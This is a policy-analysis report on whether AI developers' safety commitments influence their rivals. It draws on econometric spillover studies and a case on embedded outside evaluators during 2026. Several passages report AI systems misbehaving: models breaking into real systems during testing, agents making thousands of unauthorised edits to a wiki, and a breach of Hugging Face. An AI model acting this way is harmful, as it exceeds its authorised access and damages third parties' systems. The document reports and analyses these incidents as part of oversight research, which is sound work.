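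Developers could make similar changes because they respond to each other's practices, because they have similar traits, such as staff with the same training, or because they face the same events. Manski also distinguishes responding to what others do from responding to what they are like. A developer might test its models for longer because its rival does, or because its rival has a good reputation that makes customers harder to win.

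Suppose an event leads every developer to add u weeks of testing, and each then responds to the average of its rivals with slope b. Everyone's testing changes by

u / (1 − b)

| Response slope (b) | Initial effect of the event (u) | Final change at every developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 0.5 | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| −0.5 | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |

In all three cases, the evaluator sees every developer add 2 weeks. In the third, each developer is undercutting the others, but the event is large enough that testing rises anyway. Recording the developers for longer wouldn't help tell the cases apart if every event reached them all equally.

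If developers need at least a month to respond to each other, an evaluator can treat changes in the first few days after a shared event as reactions to the event and later changes as possible responses to rivals. But developers react to events at different speeds, so a slow company that reacts only to the event would look like it was following its rivals. A company that learned of a rival's plans early could also respond before the rival announced them.

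Controlling for common events can also remove part of the effect being measured. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI rules, finds that modest state laws that mirrored industry practice passed, while the most ambitious proposals stalled. Anthropic's policy may therefore have influenced California's law. Adjusting for the law would leave out any influence Anthropic had through it, but not adjusting would attribute the law's entire effect to Anthropic.

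### An outside push to one developer

An event that directly changed only one developer's practice would get around the reflection problem. Economists call such an event an *instrument*. It must change developer A's practice, be unrelated to developer B's existing plans, and affect B only through what A does. In the earlier model with two developers and b = 0.5, a one-unit push to A eventually raises A by 1.33 units and B by 0.67. Dividing B's change by A's gives 0.5, which is b.

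The best-known candidate for such a comparison is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes large changes to the company's practice. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, isolated risky research from the internet and expanded its monitoring. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

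These changes easily meet the first condition, but rivals learned about the breach directly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during testing. If Anthropic then tightened its security, it could have been responding to its own incidents rather than to OpenAI's new safeguards. OpenAI also said it acted because of early evidence that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. A rival with a similarly capable model might have taken precautions even if OpenAI had not.

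The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also began with one company. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

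This can't serve as an instrument, although it looks like a rival stepping in where another refused. The pressure didn't make Anthropic drop its restrictions, so there is no change at Anthropic by which to divide the change at its rivals. Rivals also saw what the government did to a company that refused, and saw Claude rise to the top of Apple's download charts afterwards. Either could have influenced them more than Anthropic's restrictions did. Only days earlier, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause, so an evaluator couldn't easily separate the effects of the two events.

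California's law offers a third possible comparison because it doesn't cover every developer. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded the law's computing threshold. It expected other major developers to cross the threshold soon and noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it. An evaluator could check whether DeepSeek changed its practices after the law forced its larger rivals to change theirs.

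This is the most promising of the three events because the law puts no direct obligation on a company below its threshold, but it is still weak. Many covered companies already had frameworks, so the law may have changed little at first. DeepSeek also answers to the Chinese government and might expect to cross the threshold itself. A randomly timed report, as in the earlier experiments, would meet the conditions more convincingly than any of these events.

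### Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause

Evaluators can also study a second event, this time one in which the first mover weakened a commitment. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

The Midas Project shared Williams and Freund's fear that rivals would weaken their own promises in response. It predicted that if Anthropic treated the new laws as a chance to minimise its commitments, the rest of the industry would do the same. Karnofsky, who thinks the changes reduce risk, hoped other companies would make similar ones. Three of Anthropic's largest rivals have since changed their policies or practices.

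| Date in 2026 | Developer | Main changes | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Meta | Broader coverage and new public reports, but softer wording on stopping development | More capable models |
| 17 April | Google DeepMind | Earlier thresholds and stronger security | None in its list of changes |
| 28 May | OpenAI | A separate framework for legal requirements | California and EU rules |
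| 18 August | OpenAI | Paused some training, added safeguards and began rewriting its main framework | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities |

Meta's change is the closest match to what Williams and Freund feared. In its earlier framework, which METR quotes, the company said that if a model posed a critical risk it couldn't mitigate, "we will stop development". Six weeks after Anthropic's revision, Meta replaced that sentence in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* with a promise to apply the measures in a table. For critical risks, the table now lists "Develop with Mitigations".

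The change may be smaller than it sounds, because Meta still says it will continue developing such a model only after its safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level or lower. If no safeguard can do that, the company would have to stop, although it no longer says so explicitly. An evaluator would probably agree with the Future of Life Institute that Meta has weakened its pledge if they scored the wording, but might find little difference if they scored what the policy requires.

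Other parts of the framework became stricter. Meta previously looked for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and now requires safeguards for those that would "substantially contribute" to one. It added a section on loss of control and promised a public report on the risks of each frontier release. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "more rigorous" and said the company's protections had to keep pace with its models.

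The new reports resemble Anthropic's risk reports, so Meta could have copied both the transparency and the looser promise. But six weeks is a short time to write a new framework and get it approved. Meta released the framework with a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark, so it may have been working towards that launch for months.

Google DeepMind's revision mostly went in the opposite direction from Anthropic's. Its framework now covers some risks before they become severe and sets a higher security standard for models that people could seriously misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the revision a meaningful improvement and does not list a weakened promise to pause among the changes. The Future of Life Institute says Google did weaken that promise, but it may have done so in an earlier version, which Anthropic's revision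 could not have caused.

Google argues, much as Anthropic does, that some safeguards would protect society only if "all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It also allows itself to consider rivals' models when judging how much risk its own would add. An evaluator would have to check whether each passage was already in Google's 2025 versions before treating it as a response to Anthropic.

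The timing of Google's revision is also weak evidence that Google was responding to Anthropic. Google published the first three versions of its policy 263 and 230 days apart, and version 3.1 came 207 days after the third. Google's revision came 52 days after Anthropic's, and a company that revises its policy about every 230 days has roughly a one-in-five chance of doing so in any given 52-day period. An evaluator should make this calculation for every rival before counting a revision as a response.

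OpenAI loosened its policy ten months before Anthropic loosened its own. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. Its previous limit was medium risk. Any influence could therefore have run from OpenAI to Anthropic. It could also have run in both directions, since Anthropic had broadened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024.

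OpenAI's first change after February 2026 was to publish a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) said that it explained how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU code, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Anthropic had already published a separate compliance framework. OpenAI may have copied the idea of keeping legal duties apart from voluntary promises, but both companies had to satisfy the same rules. Google also faced those rules and did not publish a separate document, so the law didn't require one.

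An evaluator who looked only for weakened promises would miss the steps OpenAI took to strengthen its safety practices. In August OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals, six months after Anthropic had argued that a developer shouldn't have to promise to do so. Axios reports that OpenAI stressed it was tightening its standards as models became more capable, not simply reacting to the Hugging Face breach. In September OpenAI classed Astra as its first model with critical hacking abilities and required stronger safeguards for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes containment and monitoring that begin during research.

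None of these companies named Anthropic's revision as its reason, but stated reasons are only a partial guide. Anthropic gave more than one for the revision. According to the Midas Project, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". This fits the collective-action argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Karnofsky says that for him the change was mainly about correcting design flaws. An evaluator would count the revision as a spillover from rivals to Anthropic if they relied on Kaplan's explanation, but might not if they relied on Karnofsky's.

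Karnofsky had also been pushing for the change for about a year. If people at other companies heard about it, they could have started revising their own policies before February, and a before-and-after comparison would treat the start of their response as part of the earlier trend. Anthropic changed its policy again in April, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. A rival that strengthened its oversight in May might have been responding to that rather than to the February revision.

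Every rival could read Anthropic's new policy the day it came out, so no developer can show what would have happened without it. An evaluator could instead compare different promises within each rival's policy. If rivals were copying Anthropic, they should have weakened their promises to pause more than their promises in areas Anthropic left unchanged, such as protections against biological weapons. A new law or a more capable model might affect both kinds of promise, so the difference in how much they weakened would be better evidence of copying than the overall direction of a rival's policy.

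Meta's revision fits this pattern, at least in its wording, because it softened the language on stopping development while making much of the rest stricter. Google's April revision and OpenAI's training pause do not. One case out of three is weak evidence of copying, especially when that case depends on how an evaluator reads a single table. Dated drafts of Meta's framework would help more than further comparisons of the published versions. If Meta removed the words "we will stop development" before 24 February, Anthropic's announcement could not have been the reason.

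## What spillover studies in other industries measured

Researchers studying ordinary workplaces and large public companies have had more evidence than the few policy revisions that followed Anthropic's. They have found that one company's conduct can change how others behave, and in two cases they estimated the size of the effect.

### Publicity about a nearby workplace

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set a common rule for publicising serious violations. If an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, the regional office was supposed to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA told its staff about these cut-offs but not the public. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-offs to test whether bad publicity about one workplace made others safer.

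A facility with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but it is more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson therefore compared the neighbours of facilities just above the cut-off with the neighbours of those just below it, a method economists call *regression discontinuity*. The cut-off acts as an instrument for publicity, which avoids the reflection problem.

The main analysis covers 9,761 inspections of facilities in the same sector as the penalised facility and within 5 km of it. According to the online appendix, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near facilities just above the cut-off. OSHA's offices did not follow the rule consistently, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of a press release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection,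 a 73% fall from the average of 2.3 without one.

Johnson also estimated the effect over larger areas, each of which includes the smaller ones.

| Distance from the publicised facility | Change in violations per inspection | 95% confidence interval | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | −1.68 | −2.93 to −0.43 | 9,761 |
| Up to 10 km | −0.84 | −1.64 to −0.04 | 39,871 |
| Up to 25 km | −0.81 | −1.36 to −0.26 | 175,524 |
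| Up to 50 km | −0.66 | −1.15 to −0.17 | 390,329 |

At 5 km, the confidence interval extends to a fall of 2.93 violations, which is more than these facilities started with. So the study is much better evidence that neighbours improved than that they improved by 73%.

The average effect is smaller over a larger area, but the total effect is larger. Each group of neighbours had about 20 inspections within 5 km and about 340 within 50 km. Multiplying these counts by the estimated effects gives about 34 fewer violations within 5 km and 225 within 50 km. An evaluator who counted only the closest neighbours would have missed most of the spillover. In a 2017 working paper, Johnson counted only facilities within 5 km and concluded that OSHA would need at least 40 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. In the published article, the figure is 210.

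The main threat to the result is that inspectors find violations only at the facilities they visit. If a press release led the most dangerous facilities to prevent accidents, those facilities would be inspected less often, and the average inspection would find fewer violations even if other facilities hadn't changed. To check this, Johnson looked separately at inspections OSHA had planned in advance, which don't depend on accidents or complaints. Financial penalties fell by about 43% in these, compared with 45% in all inspections, although the estimate for planned inspections is less certain (p = 0.07). The working paper also reported fewer serious accidents near publicised facilities, and no improvement at facilities in other sectors.

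Neighbouring facilities also fixed problems they had not read about. Violations of the standards that the penalised facility had broken fell by 0.22 per inspection, and violations of all other standards fell by the same amount. An evaluator who looked only for copies of one safeguard would have missed half of the improvement.

The improvement also depended on workers. Within 10 km, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection in areas where unions were relatively common, but had no measurable effect where unions were rare. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly demands from their staff. As the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) explains, bad publicity gives workers more leverage, and unions help them use it. AI researchers' leverage comes mostly from rival job offers instead of unions, but the finding makes Amodei's account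 of how recruits spread good practices more plausible.

### When one company's failure hurts its whole industry

Johnson measured how workplaces responded to a neighbour's failure, not to a neighbour's voluntary safety improvements. A manager who reads about a penalty may want to avoid the same embarrassment, but has no such reason to act when a competitor buys better equipment, and may be glad that the competitor's costs have gone up. For AI developers, the study is therefore more relevant to incidents such as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face than to the adoption of a new framework.

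A failure can also harm companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how the American chemical industry lost the public's trust in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the whole industry often suffers when companies fail to regulate themselves.

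An accident at one company can lower public opinion of its rivals, which gives companies a reason to care about each other's safety. Large chemical companies responded by writing common standards. But the polls can't show how much of the decline in opinion was due to Bhopal, because opinion of every chemical company fell together and other accidents happened in the same decade. An evaluator would have the same difficulty isolating the effect of a major AI incident.

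Like the public, investors may react to incidents at other companies. Akbar, Ho and Truong (2025), in *Beyond Good Intentions*, study how environmental and social incidents at similar companies affect the value of a company's own social responsibility programme, and write of that value "unravelling". If the same happened in AI, a rival's mistake could reduce the reward a developer gets for being careful.

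### Close votes on shareholder proposals

The closest parallel to a developer adopting a safety commitment comes from shareholder votes. Shareholders of American companies can propose that their company do more for the environment, its staff or its community. In *Peer effects of corporate social responsibility*, Cao, Liang and Zhan (2019) studied whether competitors also do more when such a proposal passes.

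Companies that face these proposals differ from companies that don't, so a simple comparison would be misleading. But when a proposal passes with 51% of the vote at one company and fails with 49% at another, chance probably decided the outcomes. The two companies' competitors should also be similar, except that one group has just seen a rival make a commitment. *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (Flammer, 2013) had already used close votes to study the companies that held them, and found that their share prices rose when a proposal passed.

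In a conference version of their paper, Cao and colleagues report that they collected 1,407 votes from 1997 to 2011 and identified 3,452 competitors by comparing the product descriptions in companies' annual reports. The outcome was a score for each competitor's conduct in the following year, based on data from a ratings firm. The scale runs from −4 to 4, but most companies' scores are close together, with a standard deviation of 0.42.

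Competitors scored 0.16 points higher after a proposal narrowly passed than after one narrowly failed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.21. They tended to improve in the area the vote was about. After votes on environmental proposals, for instance, only their environmental scores rose significantly. Companies of similar size that sold different products did not respond.

The improvement came from new initiatives, such as recycling programmes. The researchers found no significant fall in the harmful conduct that the ratings firm also recorded, such as hazardous waste. If AI developers responded the same way, an evaluator who counted their commitments would find imitation, even though incidents might not have fallen measurably.

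The study's greatest weakness is that few votes were close and very few passed. Cao and colleagues had to include proposals with anywhere from about 34% to 66% support to get just 135 votes. Of the 38,630 observations in the full sample, 945 followed a proposal that passed, which would be only about 34 passing votes if each involved the average number of competitors. All the competitors of one company share the result of its vote, but the standard errors group observations by firm instead of by vote, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow. When the researchers halved the range of votes around 50%, the estimate fell to 0.10.

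The votes were also not binding. Cao and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of an implemented proposal by dividing the change among competitors by the increase in the chance of implementation, much as Johnson did with press releases. They had no direct record of implementation, so they tried four ways of measuring it.

| Evidence that the company implemented the proposal | Increase in that chance when a proposal narrowly passed (percentage points) | Estimated effect on competitors' scores |
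|---|---|---|
| Its own rating improved | 10 | 0.95 |
| Its social score from another ratings firm improved | 43 | 0.50 |
| Its environmental score from that firm improved | 24 | 0.90 |
| News reports or company documents | 67 | 0.18 |

The largest estimate is about five times the smallest, although all four concern the same kind of vote. The calculation also assumes that a vote affects competitors only if the company acts on it, but Cao and colleagues found that competitors responded to some proposals that passed and were never implemented. The response was weaker than for implemented proposals, but it suggests that a commitment can influence rivals even when the company that made it doesn't change its practice.

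It is less clear why competitors followed. In the three days around a vote, their share prices did 0.58 percentage points worse if the proposal passed. The conference version attributes the copying mainly to herding, in which companies imitate each other without working out whether it is worthwhile. The published version instead calls it a strategic response to a competitive threat, because the losses were concentrated among companies that would have found it hard to catch up. In Sim (2018), Liang describes a "multiplier" effect, in which one company's efforts lead to more across the market. That description is a reasonable reading of the main estimate, but the same authors explained the estimate in two different ways, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that either explanation would apply to AI.

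Lenders may also put pressure on companies. Farida, Lin and Yang (2025), in *The Spillover of Corporate ES on Bank Loan Cost*, applied the close-vote method to environmental and social proposals from 2005 to 2021. When a proposal passed, similar companies paid an average of 0.38 percentage points more for bank loans over the following year. The increase was larger for companies that already had greater environmental and social risks, and it came mainly from banks with less expertise in these risks or less incentive to price them. Some of these banks may therefore have reacted to the news without knowing much about the borrower. AI developers that borrow heavily to build data centres could face similar pressure after a rival's commitment.

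Several AI developers are public companies, so an evaluator could in principle use shareholder votes on AI safety proposals. The method can be used even if rivals know about the vote, because it compares what happens after different votes. However, it needs many votes. If six developers each held two a year, then at the rates in Cao and colleagues' sample, only about one vote a year would get between 34% and 66% support, and a proposal would pass about once every three or four years.

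### Members and non-members of a voluntary scheme

The standards that chemical companies wrote after Bhopal resemble frontier safety frameworks more closely than anything in the other studies does. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The programme included more than 100 management practices but didn't specify how much pollution a company could release. Companies assessed their own progress, and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

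King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered emissions of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by how dangerous each one is, from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. By 1996, 160 of the companies were members. The researchers found no evidence that membership had made companies improve faster. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox's research showed that members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole.

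The obvious objection is that members were different from the start. Companies were more likely to join if they were large, well known, or polluted more than others of their size and type. King and Lenox suggest that some may have wanted the reputation that came with membership without the effort. They call this a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer easily tell careful companies from careless ones. An evaluator should consider whether AI developers that published a framework just before the Seoul deadline had the same motive.

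Later research that tried to deal with these differences made the programme look worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables to account for which companies chose to join. In several versions of an early analysis, members' plants increased their toxic air pollution by 7–9% relative to other plants. This was a substantial difference, since average pollution across all plants was falling by about 6% a year.

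The programme also changed. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* explains that from 2005 all members had to obtain certification from an independent assessor. Results from the 1990s therefore don't measure how well the stricter version worked.

This research covers thousands of facilities, but none of it measures the spillover, because comparing members with non-members again gives only the difference between the programme's effects on the two groups. King and Lenox thought the programme might help both groups. It required members to check the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary, and it could have led the public to expect more of every chemical company.

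One of King and Lenox's two measures scores each facility against others of its size and type in the same year, so it could not have detected an improvement that both groups shared. Some ways of grading AI developers have the same flaw. If an index gave its highest mark to whichever developer was safest that year, its average could stay the same while the whole industry became safer or more dangerous.

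The researchers' other measure, the percentage change in a company's emissions, could show an improvement shared by members and non-members. But the researchers would still need to know how much emissions would have fallen without Responsible Care. They could estimate this by comparing non-members that sold chemicals to members with non-members that didn't, since members had to check only their own suppliers and customers. Published frontier safety frameworks don't create two such groups to compare.

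### What AI developers lack

In the two studies that measured a spillover, assignment was close to random and some companies were unlikely to be affected by the event. Neither was true of Responsible Care, and having thousands of facilities to study could not make up for that.

| | Workplace press releases | Close votes | Responsible Care | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the study | 482 groups of neighbours | 135 fairly close votes | 3,606 facilities | About a dozen companies |
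| What decided who was exposed | A cut-off the public didn't know about | A few percentage points of the vote | Companies' own choices | Companies' own choices |
| Who was unlikely to respond | Other sectors | Companies with different products | Unclear | Possibly nobody |
| Source of the outcome data | Government inspectors | A ratings firm | Reports that companies had to file | Mostly the developers themselves |

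Governments could supply some of what evaluators lack. Regular inspections of AI developers would provide outcome data that don't depend on what each company chooses to publish. A regulator could also copy OSHA's rule and publicise only violations above a cut-off that developers don't know. Publicity would then be nearly random for violations close to the cut-off, but there would be few of them. An evaluator would also have to compare periods instead of companies, as with the randomly timed reports.

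These studies give an evaluator reason to expect that AI developers will sometimes become more careful when a rival gets bad publicity, and will sometimes copy a rival's commitments. They don't provide a number for calculating the size of either effect among AI developers. A 73% fall in workplace violations can't be converted into weeks of model testing, and even among public companies the effect of an implemented proposal ranged from 0.18 to 0.95 depending on how the researchers defined implementation. Researchers and journals may also be less likely to publish studies that find no spillover, which would make imitation look more common than it is.

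The industries also differ from AI in what a company can gain by being less careful. A poultry plant that ignores a safety rule may save money, but it doesn't gain a chance to overtake every other plant permanently. AI developers may believe that a lead of a few months could be very valuable, and the models of racing suggest that some would then respond to a rival's caution by speeding up. Neither Johnson nor Cao and colleagues studied companies in that position. Their results are therefore more useful for predicting whether a developer will copy a visible safeguard that takes little time to adopt than for predicting whether it will delay a release because a rival has.

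## A worked case: outside evaluators inside AI companies, September to December 2026

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI developer. Outsiders can see this safeguard, and a company can introduce it within weeks. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI made a similar promise the same day. If one developer's commitments influence another's, researchers have a good chance of detecting it in this case, but the result depends heavily on what counts as adoption.

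### The sequence of events

On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI development. He committed Anthropic, whatever its rivals did, to giving a team of evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see and could publish without its editorial control.

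Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same thing that day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, also responded favourably to the essay within a few days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI each promise employee-like access |
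| 22 September | OpenAI publishes its priorities and principles for outside assessors |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR has begun to receive employee-like access |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four assessors |
| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord |
| 31 December | Deadline for the six companies to hire an external auditor |

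Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical and sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

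The accord originally had no dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the six companies agreed in December that by the end of the month they would each hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place, and they aim to hold a board-level review by the same date. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

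These agreements show that Google, Meta and SpaceX made a pledge, but not that they have carried it out. An evaluator also shouldn't assume that the three companies had no outside scrutiny before the pledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. To record what each company has done since September, the evaluator would need to check that company's announcements and ask the organisations that might be working inside it.

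### The same pledge, different practices

OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge within a day, but its practice two months later was different. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the positions of two of OpenAI's four assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
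| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |

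The details about METR come from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six, the same number METR has at Anthropic, so counting evaluators would show no difference between the companies.

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. It isn't taking payment for the pilot. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in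 early 2027.

Access to people differs too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

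Even within OpenAI, "embedded assessor" covers several jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire would belong in a study of whether outside experts make training safer, but might be left out of one on public accountability.

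Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names alongside METR. Anyone studying the practice would have to check each evaluator's terms separately. METR has worked under more than one set of terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they began the review before the new terms. They relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR published the review on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new terms, so sorting reviews by publication date would put this one under the wrong terms.

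In practice, Anthropic asked for no redactions to that review. But it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers which of them depended on the missing evidence. The difference doesn't mean that Anthropic became more secretive, because the second assessment dealt with information that could help competitors. Since a developer's redactions can vary this much, an evaluator should record separately what the developer is allowed to remove and what it actually removes.

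These differences can change a study's result. Each date below is a defensible answer to when a company adopted embedded evaluators.

| What counts as adoption | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promising employee-like access | 12 September | 12 September |
| Announcing agreements with embedded evaluators | 15 October | 16 November |
| Providing employee-like access | 15 October | Not under the November agreements |

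OpenAI followed immediately by the first definition, a month later by the second, and not at all by the third. These definitions describe hidden versions of the treatment, which SUTVA rules out by assumption.

### Four explanations for OpenAI's response

OpenAI might have copied Anthropic, but it had other reasons to bring in outsiders that autumn.

| Explanation | Evidence to expect | Evidence in the record |
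|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A quick response that repeats Anthropic's distinctive terms | A same-day pledge of employee-like access, which the November agreements don't deliver |
| The summer's incidents | New precautions at several developers, starting before September | Both companies slowed some training, and Amodei cited the Hugging Face breach |
| Government pressure | Changes that follow the accord's dates and terms | OpenAI cited the accord in November, but made its pledge 17 days before the signing |
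| Plans OpenAI already had | Drafts or negotiations from before 12 September | Earlier outside testing and joint research, but no dated plan for embedding |

The shared date and wording are the best evidence that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. Mowshowitz describes Altman's pledge as a response, and NPR lists Anthropic's announcement among the events that preceded it. Neither account includes evidence from inside OpenAI about how Altman decided. If he was copying Anthropic, the pressure probably came from publicity, because the mechanism Amodei usually cites, in which recruits tell rival companies why they rejected their offers, could hardly have worked in a day.

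**The summer's incidents.** OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July was a common shock, an event that affects several developers at once. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents. The breach also gave developers a specific reason to let evaluators in earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

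The breach explains why both companies might want evaluators, but it had been public for weeks by 12 September, so more recent news could help explain the date. Nolan reports that researchers had found an earlier, undisclosed episode in which OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki. That same week, Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

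The breach at OpenAI could explain OpenAI's pledge without imitation, but it also influenced Anthropic's pledge, which may then have influenced OpenAI's. Amodei gave the breach as one of his two main reasons for the new plan, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. A study that started on 12 September would record any effect of Anthropic's pledge on OpenAI's as a spillover, but would miss the breach's effect on Anthropic's.

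**Government pressure.** The accord can't directly explain a pledge that came before it, though the companies may have known the accord was coming. According to Nolan, American politicians were already discussing urgent regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. That possibility would give companies a reason to comply early.

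The accord is a better explanation for the November agreements. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Anthropic had cited both its own pledge and the accord when it announced METR's access. The accord asked companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI's pilots plausibly meet that request.

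But Anthropic may also have influenced the accord. Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic "advocated similar steps across the industry" to the one it had taken. If officials added the passage on auditors because of Anthropic's pledge, some of the government's pressure on OpenAI was an indirect effect of that pledge. Drafts of the accord from before and after 12 September would help settle this.

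**Existing plans.** OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. Apollo and OpenAI had already done joint research on how to stop models from scheming, and by late September Apollo had spent a couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator. This earlier work would have made a quick agreement easier, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI already planned to host evaluators when Anthropic made its pledge.

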